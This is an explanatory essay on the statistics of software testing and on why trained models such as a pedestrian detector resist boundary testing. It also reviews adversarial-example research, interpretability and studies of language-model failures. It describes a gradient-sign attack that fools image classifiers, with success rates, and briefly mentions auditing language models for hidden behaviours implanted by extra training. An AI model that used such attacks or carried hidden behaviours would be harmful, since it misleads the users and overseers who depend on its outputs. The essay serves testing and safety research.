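For other targets, the numbers are:

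| Failure rate to rule out | Passes for 95% confidence | Passes for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below a given limit, a tester needs roughly three divided by that limit in tests, all of which must pass. Greater confidence takes relatively few extra tests, but a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many. After N passes and no failures, the tester can rule out failure rates above 1 − 0.05^(1/N) at the same 95% confidence, which is about 0.3% for 1,000 passes.

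Hamlet and Taylor use this kind of calculation to show how little a typical set of targeted tests proves. Suppose a tester runs one test in each of 100 classes, and all pass. Even if these tests are as informative as random ones, they give high confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25. Choosing the classes better can't make up for running thousands or millions too few tests.

The calculation holds only if the draws are independent and follow the operational profile, the oracle detects every failure, and the program stays the same. If developers repair the program after a failed test, they must start counting again.

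A brake that receives ten readings a second processes 3,000 readings in five minutes of driving, but each one closely resembles the last, so they are not 3,000 independent tests. Frankl and colleagues suggest treating a whole sequence of inputs from a standard starting state as one test. For the brake, this could be a complete approach to a pedestrian, and the failure rate would then be the share of approaches in which the brake does something wrong.

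The profile may be even harder to get right. Chen and colleagues note that developers often don't know how people will use a new product, and that usage may vary between users. For example, a manufacturer that samples approaches on dry motorways learns little about wet city streets.

This method cannot practically show that a failure rate is very low. To rule out one failure in a million approaches at 95% confidence, the brake would have to pass about three million tests. At one minute each on a test track, they would take 5.7 years without a break. A simulator could run them faster, but the result would hold for the road only if the simulator produced the same failures.

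### More failures found, little reliability gained

Developers also want the program to fail less often after testing, and finding many failures doesn't guarantee this. Frankl and colleagues calculated the effect of testing for a program with six failure regions. Users hit the largest on 1% of inputs and each of the others on 0.1%, so θ is 1.5%. The developers want to reduce θ to 1%, and they perfectly fix every failure they see. To reach 1%, they have to eliminate either the large region or all five small ones.

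Six random tests from the operational profile have a 9% chance of finding any failure and a 5.8% chance of reaching the target. Suppose instead that a tester divides the inputs into six classes, one around each region, and takes one test from each. The tester has excellent intuition about the small regions, so each of those tests has a 50% chance of hitting its region, 500 times the rate in ordinary use. The test for the large region has only a 1% chance. This tester finds at least one failure 97% of the time but reaches the target only 4.1% of the time. The program's average failure rate is 1.24% after these tests and 1.44% after the random ones, a much smaller difference than one would expect from the number of failures found.

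Targeted tests do far better if the tester can also guess which failures users will meet most often. In another calculation, a program has one failure region that users hit on 1 input in 1,000 and 19 smaller ones that they hit on 1 in 10,000 each. The targeted tests are good at finding the large region and almost useless against the others. After 400 tests, the average failure rate is 0.226% with targeted tests and 0.250% with random ones. After 10,000 tests, it is still about 0.19% with targeted tests but 0.07% with random ones. The best choice can therefore change during a project, but the tester can't calculate when, because that depends on faults nobody has found yet.

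In these examples, every failure is equally bad. Chen and colleagues cite work by Tsoukalas and others that takes harm into account. To get the lowest possible upper limit on expected harm when the tests pass, a tester should make the number of tests in each class proportional to how often its inputs occur multiplied by the harm a failure there would cause.

For the brake, suppose that a child runs out in 1 of every 10,000 approaches, and that a failure in this situation does 100 times as much harm as in others. The rule then assigns it about 1% of the tests, or 30 out of 3,000. Random tests from the operational profile would probably include none. But if the tester draws the 30 at random from situations in which a child runs out, and all of them pass, this rules out only failure rates above about 10%. To show that the brake fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of these situations, the tester would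 need 2,995 passes from them alone, with the children's size, speed and clothing varying as they do on real roads.

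## Why the same choice of tests reveals less about a trained model

One boundary test can replace thousands of random tests because the tester already knows a lot about written programs. That knowledge rests on five premises, and the braking rule satisfies all of them:

| Premise | How the braking rule satisfies it |
|---|---|
| The specification names the classes. | The car should brake at distances of at most 1.5 seconds times the closing speed. |
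| The program contains matching conditions. | One line of code compares the distance with that limit. |
| The program treats the inputs in a class alike. | All inputs that meet the condition run the same instructions. |
| Faults are small slips from a correct program. | A programmer types 1.2 for 1.5. |
| A few variables are enough to cause a failure. | Every failure depends only on distance and closing speed. |

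The pedestrian detector doesn't fully satisfy any of them.

### No written border and no matching condition

A specification can require the detector to recognise pedestrians and can settle doubtful cases in words, for example by including people in wheelchairs and excluding people on posters. But the detector receives pixel values, and the developers have to train a model because nobody can write down which pixel values show a pedestrian.

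Developers of a trained model supply labelled examples instead of a specification. Yoo's lecture on software testing, *SE4AI + AI4SE w/ DNNs and LLMs*, says training data plays the role that the specification plays for written code. The examples give the answer for particular pictures but don't determine where the border between them lies. Countless borders would separate a photograph of a man from a photograph of a coat on a hanger. The one the model learns depends on the other training pictures, the design of the network and the random numbers it started from.

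A tester who can't find the border in the specification might look for it in the program. Yoo notes that a short program for classifying triangles has a separate condition for each kind of triangle, while a neural network's code only lists the layers of calculation. Every picture goes through the same layers, so a single test runs almost all the code.

The network does contain conditions of a sort. In a common design, each of its small units, called neurons, adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total only if it is above zero. But 1,000 such neurons can be on or off in up to 2^1000 combinations, and none of their conditions corresponds to a line in the specification.

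Testing the parts separately is difficult for the same reason. A tester can check the code that converts kilometres per hour because its correct output is known, but nobody has specified what the third layer of a detector should return. In *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers, Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) observe that a model's behaviour emerges from the whole system. Low accuracy, for example, may result from a combination of the training data, the training program and the software library.

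### Faults that are not slips

The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers usually write programs that are close to correct. Training a model, by contrast, starts from random numbers and stops when the errors on the available pictures are small enough. Yoo suggests that part of the hypothesis may still apply, because the training data may be almost complete but lack some outliers. For example, a collection of street scenes might include every common kind of pedestrian but nobody carrying a large box.

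Even if that omission is small, it can cause failures across a large range of inputs. When a programmer moves a border from 1.5 to 1.2 seconds, anyone can work out which inputs fail. The detector's output for people with boxes, however, depends on everything it learned from other pictures, so it might recognise all of them, none, or only those whose legs are visible.

The effects of repairing a trained model are also less predictable. Correcting 1.2 to 1.5 changes the program's answers only inside the wedge. Retraining the detector with pictures of people carrying boxes may adjust every number in the model, and its answers may change for pictures without boxes. The developers therefore have to rerun the tests that passed before.

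Some of the mistakes are still ordinary programming mistakes. Developers write the code that resizes the camera pictures, converts their colours and compares the detector's score with a threshold. Boundary tests find mistakes in this code as they do in other software.

### A few variables among 150,528

Kuhn and colleagues found that most failures in written code take only a few conditions to trigger, so a tester can cover every combination of values for every group of four inputs. Image classifiers commonly receive pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, green and blue value, which makes 150,528 inputs.

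A tester could similarly cover the combinations of any four inputs in a picture. The inputs form about 2 × 10^19 groups of four, but each picture tests one combination in every group at once. If each input can only be dark or light, fewer than 1,000 randomly filled pictures can cover all the combinations. These pictures would all be coloured speckle, though, so a detector that handled them correctly might still miss every pedestrian.

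Changing a few input values can make a network fail. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) argues mathematically that this follows naturally from dividing a space with very many dimensions into a limited number of labelled regions. These failures differ from the ones Kuhn and colleagues counted, which a tester could describe with a few fixed conditions. In a picture, which pixels matter and what values cause a failure depend on the rest of the picture.

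### How small changes add up

With so many inputs, negligible changes to each one can add up to a large effect. Suppose a simple detector multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results into a score, and answers "pedestrian" if the score is high enough. All n weights have the same size w, but some are positive and some negative. If the inputs vary independently from picture to picture, each with a standard deviation of 1, the score has a standard deviation of w√n.

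Now somebody shifts every input by 0.01, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each shift raises the score by 0.01w, so together they raise it by 0.01wn. Measured in standard deviations of the score, the change is

0.01wn / (w√n) = 0.01√n.

| Number of inputs | Change in the score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 1 |
| 150,528 | 3.9 |

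The shift hardly matters with two inputs, as in the braking rule. But with 150,528 inputs, it raises a picture from an average score to a higher score than 99.99% of unaltered pictures, even though no single value has changed noticeably.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If a coin flip decides whether each input goes up or down by 0.01, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by 0.01 standard deviations, however many inputs there are. To move it by one standard deviation, the coin flips would have to land 100 standard deviations from their average, which will never happen in practice. A tester who adds random noise to pictures can therefore see every test pass even though each picture is very close to one that fails. Random camera noise is just as unlikely to reach these failures, so their closeness is little evidence of how often the detector fails on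 the road.

Neighbouring pixels are in fact correlated. Suppose the inputs come in pairs with a correlation of 0.95. If the two weights in each pair have opposite signs, their contributions nearly cancel in ordinary pictures, and the worst shift moves the score by about 17 standard deviations, compared with only 2.8 if the weights have the same sign. In this simple model, a detector that relies on fine contrasts between neighbouring pixels is much easier to disrupt than one that relies on broad areas of light and dark.

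### Adversarial examples and the linear explanation

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used the adding-up argument to explain why such inputs exist. It argued that networks are too linear, meaning that their scores respond to small changes much as the simple detector's score does. Earlier researchers had suspected that networks were too irregular.

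This explanation led to a fast method of attack. A program calculates, for each input value, whether raising it would increase or reduce the model's error. It then shifts every value up or down by the same small amount, whichever increases the error. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the numbers in the model instead of the values in the picture.

The method changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, by shifting pixel values no more than the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. On handwritten digits, the shift was a quarter of the range from black to white, but people could still read the digits. It raised the error rate of a linear model that told 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of these altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

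Goodfellow and colleagues also compared worst-case shifts with random ones. A network trained on digits with random shifts still misclassified at least 86% of the adversarial examples, while a larger network trained on adversarial examples misclassified 17.9%.

The linear explanation is incomplete, though. In a network whose neurons switch on at zero, the score changes at a steady rate only until some neuron switches on or off. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed a way to find every such switch on the straight line between two inputs. They found many switches between a picture and its adversarial version, usually more than on a line in a random direction. There would be none if the linear explanation were exactly right. The rate of change along the line differed from the rate at the start by more than 250% on average.

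Attacks that take many small steps, recalculating the direction each time, also work better than attacks that take one big step. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) treat this as evidence against the linear explanation, because the best direction never changes in a truly linear model.

### What researchers think now

Researchers still don't agree on why adversarial examples exist. One recent proposal is that superposition causes them. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons, which makes those features interfere with each other slightly. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that an attacker can slightly activate many interfering features so that their effects add up. This resembles the linear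 argument, with features in place of pixels.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small artificial networks that had to fit 100 features into 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training on adversarial examples reduced the superposition. They could not vary superposition directly in a real image classifier, so the evidence there is weaker. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training has this effect because the network gives up features that are useful on ordinary data but that small changes destroy, which leaves fewer features to fit in. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for a network to be vulnerable, so it can't be the whole explanation.

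Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. They started with pictures of random noise and adjusted the pixels until a network confidently assigned each picture to a chosen class. They then measured how many independent directions the resulting pictures varied in. For ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, they found more than 130,000 out of a possible 150,528. Real photographs of one class vary in only about 20. If each class fills nearly the whole space of possible pictures, any photograph will be close to a region where the network gives a wrong answer.

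Among 18 networks that classify tiny pictures, those that resisted attacks better had classes with fewer dimensions, as the explanation predicts. But the two measurements are not independent. If a tiny change to the initial noise is enough to make a network confident, the noise stays almost intact, and because noise varies in every direction, the class appears to have many dimensions. The high dimension is therefore partly another sign that wrong answers are close by, rather than a separate cause of vulnerability.

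Whatever the cause, the problem remains unsolved. One of the most resistant networks in the comparison still failed on 29% of test pictures when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

### Between two passes, and beyond them

If a detector's score were linear, two passes would vouch for everything between them, because a straight line that is above zero at both ends is above zero in the middle. Three neurons are enough to break this guarantee. Suppose a detector has to recognise pedestrians up to 50 metres away, and its score for a particular pedestrian at distance d is

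1 − 0.2 × max(0, d − 20) + 0.4 × max(0, d − 30) − 0.2 × max(0, d − 40).

The detector answers "pedestrian" when its score is above zero. The score is 1 up to 20 metres, falls to −1 at 30 metres, returns to 1 at 40 and stays there. The detector therefore passes tests at 10, 20, 40, 49.9 and 50 metres but misses the pedestrian from 25 to 35. A programmer is unlikely to write such a rule by accident, but training can produce one if, for example, the data contain few pedestrians at about 30 metres.

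Sotoudeh and Thakur found a similar stretch in a network that advises pilots how to avoid a collision. When they varied the distance of an aircraft approaching head-on, the network advised a weak left turn over one range of distances, except for a stretch in the middle where it advised a strong one. Tests at regularly spaced distances missed this stretch. They also examined three classifiers for tiny photographs, in which the straight line from a black picture to a test photograph crossed about 2,600 to 14,000 linear pieces on average. A classifier's score can change direction wherever two pieces meet.

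Passing tests at the edge of the familiar inputs is equally weak evidence of how a trained model will handle inputs beyond that edge. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave a digit classifier images of random noise, it assigned 98% of them to some digit with more than 50% confidence.

"Nearby" is also ambiguous for pictures. Yoo notes that a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 has obvious neighbours, such as 3, 4 and 6, whereas the neighbours of a road scene might be the same road with less light, more pedestrians or rain. Two photographs of a street taken an hour apart may show the same thing even though nearly every pixel differs. The model gives different answers for a photograph and its adversarial version, although the two are almost identical in every pixel.

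### Borders that matter to people

Testers can still name boundaries that matter to people, such as dusk, a child's twelfth birthday or a distance of 50 metres, but the detector's behaviour doesn't necessarily change there. The detector receives neither the time of day nor anyone's birth date. A well-lit street at midnight may be easier for it than the shadow under a bridge at noon, and a tall eleven-year-old can look much like a short adult.

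Distance affects how a person appears in the picture mainly by changing their size. A person's height in the picture is proportional to their real height divided by their distance, so a child of 1.2 metres at 40 metres looks as tall as an adult of 1.8 metres at 60. Suppose the detector misses anyone who looks smaller than that. An adult dummy would pass the test at both 49.9 and 50.0 metres, but the detector would miss every 1.2-metre child between 40 and 50 metres.

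Tests at dusk or at 50 metres can still be worthwhile, because the requirements may mention these conditions and poor light could plausibly cause errors. But these tests are guesses about where the detector is weak, whereas a test at 30.0 metres checks a distance at which the braking rule must change its output.

### Small models with meaningful inputs

These difficulties come from the kind of task more than from training itself. If the developers replaced the coded braking rule with a trained network that receives the same two readings, the specification would still define where the answer should change. A tester could therefore run the same boundary tests, or even try all 401,401 pairs of readings.

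For small networks with more inputs, testers can calculate borders along chosen lines. Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate their method with an invented network that scores loan applications. Its approval score is

max(0, 3 − 1.7 × age + income),

with income in thousands of dollars. Suppose an applicant is 20 years old and earns $30,000, and expects to earn $50,000 at 30, with steady rises in between. The expression after the comma is −1 at the start and 2 at the end. It changes at a steady rate, so it reaches zero after a third of the time, when the applicant is 23 years and 4 months old and earns about $36,700. The score is zero before that point and rises after it. A tester can now check whether the bank really wants its border there.

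In larger networks, the method follows the line layer by layer and records each point where a neuron switches. This often takes only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 neurons. In the collision-avoidance network, it revealed positions behind the aircraft where an intruder on the left might cause a weak left turn, towards the intruder. The tester could recognise this as suspicious because the inputs were distances and angles, which people can interpret. The method also works on pictures, but most points on the line between two photographs are blends of both, and no requirement specifies what the detector should output for a blend.

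### Reading the network for test ideas

Testers might also learn more by looking inside the model. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a network do, and in 2026 several of them found more readable structure than most of the field had expected. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers can describe a language model's calculations as compactly with its own neurons as with features they extract using a second model.

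In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's output. Cammarata also revisits InceptionV1, an early image classifier whose last layer had seemed almost unreadable. After some ordinary improvements to the design, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

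*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, examines what neurons contribute to a language model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

Such findings can suggest tests. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a famous neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks it responded to a V shape they share. A tester could therefore try other objects with a V shape. If a neuron in the pedestrian detector responded to pairs of legs, the tester could try people whose long coats hide their legs, and trestle tables, which also have legs.

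There is some evidence that this works in practice. Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in language models that had received extra training.

People disagree about how much of a network can be understood this way. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted how many neurons a model needs for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about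 twenty times as many as the smallest.

Cammarata's essay argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the mixed neurons in InceptionV1, which also complicates the debate about adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis inferred superposition in their real classifier from how hard it was to separate its features. If Cammarata's argument extends to that classifier, the difficulty may have had another cause.

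Even a perfect description of every neuron wouldn't give a tester an exact boundary like 30.0 metres. A tester who knows that a neuron responds to legs still doesn't know how much of a leg must be visible before the detector's answer changes, since that depends on the other neurons too. For now, interpretability is more useful for deciding what to suspect. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has shifted its focus from fully understanding networks to work with more immediate safety uses, such as tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

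### Harm doesn't depend on how the system was built

Choosing tests by harm requires none of the five premises, because a car that hits a child does the same damage whether a programmer mistyped a number or the training set lacked pictures of children. The workshop on SMIRK identified missed pedestrians and ghost braking by considering what the car might do, and both would be hazards with any kind of detector.

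A fault tree still works for a trained model too, but it stops earlier. Analysts can trace a collision back to a detector that missed a child half hidden by a van. If the detector were written code, they could then find the faulty line and test the inputs around it. With a trained detector, they may only be able to suspect a cause, such as too few half-hidden children in the training data.

A single critical test also covers less when the system is a trained model. The braking rule receives only a distance and a speed, so the colour of the child's coat can't affect its answer. The detector's input includes the coat, the child's posture, the van and the light, and any of these might change its answer. If it recognises a child-sized dummy in a red coat beside a white van, the tester still has to try a grey coat beside a grey van.

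## Where trained models fail, and whether people can predict it

A tester who can't try every coat beside every van has to guess which combinations the detector will miss. Most research on whether people can make such guesses is about language models, which answer questions in text and often accept pictures. These models get their behaviour from data, as the detector does, and people have strong intuitions about which questions should be easy for a model.

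### Easy questions that models get wrong

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them.

The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, began with mistakes that people had posted on social media after the release of new models. They wrote fresh questions of the same kinds and kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Each question also had to be easy to explain, solvable with common sense, and surprising for a leading model to miss. They then wrote variants of each question, such as by renaming things or changing the layout of a picture, and again kept only those that at least one model got wrong.

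Four people tried each original question without tools. The researchers dropped a question and its variants if fewer than three of the four got it right, or if a later check found it ambiguous. This left 136 families of four questions. People answered the original questions in these families correctly 90.8% of the time, typically in about a minute.

Each model answered every question six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 right answers in total. For the same five models, the average was only 86%.

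Occasional mistakes lower the stricter score much more. If a model gets a question right in five of six tries, its single-try score is 83%. Its score for getting four out of four right is only 33%, because just five of the 15 ways to pick four of the six answers leave out the wrong one.

Some of the drop to 86% is therefore arithmetic. A model with an independent 97.8% chance of being right on each try would get all 16 tries right only 70% of the time. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single tries, yet it got all 16 right in 92.4% of cases, because most of its wrong answers came from a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always missed and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

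About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. Hidden or overlapping objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, contributed to 16% of the cases. An AI model assigned these causes, but a second one agreed with it 84% of the time. Pictures accompany 58% of the questions, which partly explains the 73%.

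When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned longer, its score for 16 right answers rose from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on questions about what a picture shows.

### The effect of choosing questions that models had missed

Because the researchers kept only questions that some model had missed, the scores exaggerate how often models fail on easy questions in general. Suppose test writers try 10,000 easy questions and keep the 200 that an older model gets wrong. A new model that gets 8 of those 200 wrong and all the others right scores 96% on the test but 99.92% on the full 10,000. Nobody can turn the test score into a failure rate without knowing how many questions the writers discarded and how often users ask such questions.

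The selection matters less for another conclusion, that the failures of older models can help a tester find failures in newer ones. Of the 18 models, 16 came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so they couldn't have chosen questions that those models would miss. The new models still missed some, which shows that the older failures were useful guides. But this targeting is far less precise than a boundary test. GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer in about 1 of every 45 tries, on questions selected because models found them difficult.

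The families also show that one passed test reveals little about similar inputs. All four questions in a family require the same skill, but a model that failed on one was only slightly more likely to fail on the others. Among the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model failed at least once on one question and got the other three right on every try. A tester who treated the four questions as one class and tried only one could therefore miss the failure.

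In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question. The models answered it wrong in 78 of 108 tries, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three questions combined. A manual check had found that the question was unambiguous and had the same logic as the others. A tester who had tried any of the other three would have had little reason to expect failures on the fourth.

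### What people expected of models in 2024

People often judge a model by the answers they have already seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements on 79 kinds of task.

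For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, they often reasoned as they might about a person. For example, seeing a model solve an economics problem made people more confident that it could do basic arithmetic. Meta's Llama-2 70B solved the economics problem but got the arithmetic wrong.

Vafa and colleagues used these judgements to estimate what people would expect of eight models, then scored from 0 to 1 how well those expectations matched the models' real answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 matched expectations best (0.569) when right and wrong answers counted equally, but worst (0.379) when wrong answers counted 99 times as much as right ones, as they might for medical advice.

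The other seven models scored only slightly better, at 0.381 to 0.392, so the change in ranking matters less than the low scores. With this weighting, the score depends almost entirely on questions the model got wrong. A score of about 0.38 means people would have given the model a roughly 60% chance of getting those questions right.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) examined whether models succeed on tasks that people consider easy. They gave 32 models five kinds of task, including additions, anagrams and science questions, with 15 phrasings of each. They also surveyed people to estimate how hard each item would seem.

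People's expectations of difficulty were useful on average, because all the models made more mistakes on items that people expected to be harder. But the models made mistakes at almost every level of difficulty. One exception was GPT-4, which answered science questions almost perfectly up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard items, with no clear gain on easy ones.

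In a second survey, people checked the models' answers and often accepted wrong ones, so their judgments are a poor oracle for testing. These judgments were reliable enough only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, where a reader can verify the answer by comparing letters.

All these models are now obsolete. In a later document, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of similar mistakes by newer models such as o1-preview, but examples alone can't show how common the mistakes are. *Humanity's First Exam* is better evidence that models still fail on easy questions, although the best ones now fail on far fewer.

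### Changes of wording and detail

Newer models also remain sensitive to the phrasing of a task. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared how often models followed a single instruction with how often they followed every one of ten closely related versions. For instructions about the number of words in a response, OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 96.0% to 88.0%, and the smaller Qwen3-32B from 83.1% to 40.0%. The stronger model was much steadier, but testing only one version of each instruction would still have missed many of its failures.

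A misleading detail can lower a model's accuracy more than a new phrasing can. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added red herrings to problems from a graduate economics exam, which lowered accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on average. That average includes problems the models already got wrong, where accuracy couldn't fall. On problems that a model solved at least half the time without the red herring, accuracy fell by 21.4 points.

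The red herrings did the most harm on problems that the models rated as easy. The models could identify the hardest problems, but otherwise their ratings barely predicted their success. A tester therefore can't rely on asking a model where it is likely to fail.

Changing a detail in a well-known problem is a more promising way to find failures. Kelly and colleagues cite *GSM-Symbolic*, in which Mirzadeh and others varied surface details in maths problems to check whether models had merely memorised the usual wording. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 8% of wrong answers came from accepting a false premise or solving the familiar version of a puzzle, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition was different.

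People make some of these mistakes too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) changed single words in everyday cause-and-effect problems so that a different answer became correct. In one problem, the correct answer was that the soup got colder, but people and models usually chose another answer. A tester who notices that such a question fooled them therefore has some reason to try it on a model.

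### Task length as a predictor of failure

The best-known evidence that models fail more often on tasks people find harder comes from METR, which evaluates AI models. It measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured this way, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure.

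The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) implies that a model completes a task of length t with probability

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is its 50% horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a horizon of 20 hours and β equal to 1, the formula gives:

| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
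| 1 minute | 99.92% |
| 12 minutes | 99% |
| 5 hours | 80% |
| 20 hours | 50% |

The predicted success rate never reaches 100%. This model would fail on about 1 in 1,200 one-minute tasks, and a tester can't use the formula to identify which ones. Task length can therefore predict success well for tasks that take minutes to days, even though models still make absurd mistakes on short ones.

METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it accurately would require many more tasks, and very short ones. Within a narrow range of short tasks, length may hardly predict difficulty for AI systems. Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Among tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for the systems.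 Outside this range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time people took.

Individual models can also depart from the smooth curve. According to *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an estimated horizon of 59 minutes in early 2025, yet it succeeded on almost 60% of the tasks that took people one to two hours and on none that took two to four. The human task times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in these times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the estimated pace of progress would barely change.

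Whether a model succeeds depends on the kind of task as well as its length. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tests in which models had to design new evaluations for AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A tester who knew only how long a task took people would have overestimated the models on work that requires such judgement.

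### Where human and model difficulty agree

Several studies compare difficulty for people and models item by item, and the agreement varies with the material. In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted the results of scientific experiments. They were more accurate on experiments that human experts rated as easier and more predictable, but the models' own ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy.

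Results for language puzzles are more mixed. *The Shared Word* (2026) gave Dutch word puzzles to people and models. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized model, solved 46.8% of the puzzles that all three human judgements got right and 17.8% of those that all three got wrong. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, solved 72.5% of the puzzles in the second group. How hard people find a text task may therefore be less useful for predicting a model's failures once the model is better at the task than they are.

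Larger models can also be more like people in what is hard for them. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) found that larger models' ranking of sentences by difficulty was closer to people's than smaller models' ranking was. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) found a similar trend, with one main exception. Garden-path sentences, which lead the reader to a wrong first interpretation, were harder for models than the other types, which differed from the human ranking.

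Human and model difficulty can partly agree overall and still differ greatly on some items. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used puzzles that ask for words fitting rules about their letters. Difficulty for the models matched difficulty for people moderately well overall, but more than 83% of people found "loll" and "illicit", while the models missed each 98.3% of the time. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) pooled results on grading short answers and found that items on which human graders disagreed weren't reliably harder for models. It suggests that children's spelling may confuse a model, while human graders disagree over unclear marking rules.

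In *Humanity's First Exam*, models tended to do better on the kinds of question that people did worse on. People did worst on mathematical and reasoning questions and best on questions about pictures, while models did best on mathematics and worst on pictures. Across 19 kinds of question, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. Questions that all four people solved were no easier for models than those that only three solved.

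This reversal doesn't refute the METR results. Kelly and colleagues excluded questions that every model answered easily and tried to exclude any that would be hard for people. People and models would most often agree on those questions, so a general relationship could exist without appearing in this test.

Other models may be a better guide than people to where a model will fail. In the letter puzzles, difficulty matched more closely between models than between any model and people, although the two comparisons used different measures. *RELIC* (2025) tested whether models could tell if strings of symbols followed a given set of rules, and most models had trouble with the same examples. Accuracy fell to near chance with more rules and longer strings, so size helped to predict failure here too. Testing one model would also have helped to predict the others' failures on the spatial question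 that 15 models missed.

### Teaching people a model's weaknesses

People can predict a model's failures better if someone tells them where it tends to fail. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people whether they would use GPT-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model, for each of 20 multiple-choice questions. The participants then learned descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and made the same choices again, and 18 of the 20 were better at anticipating its failures.

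The improvement was uneven. For elementary mathematics, the share of correct predictions rose from 60% to 92%, but for questions about moral scenarios it fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because participants applied some descriptions to questions the descriptions didn't fit. The participants were mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. They all received the teaching and saw the same questions twice, so practice may explain part of the gain.

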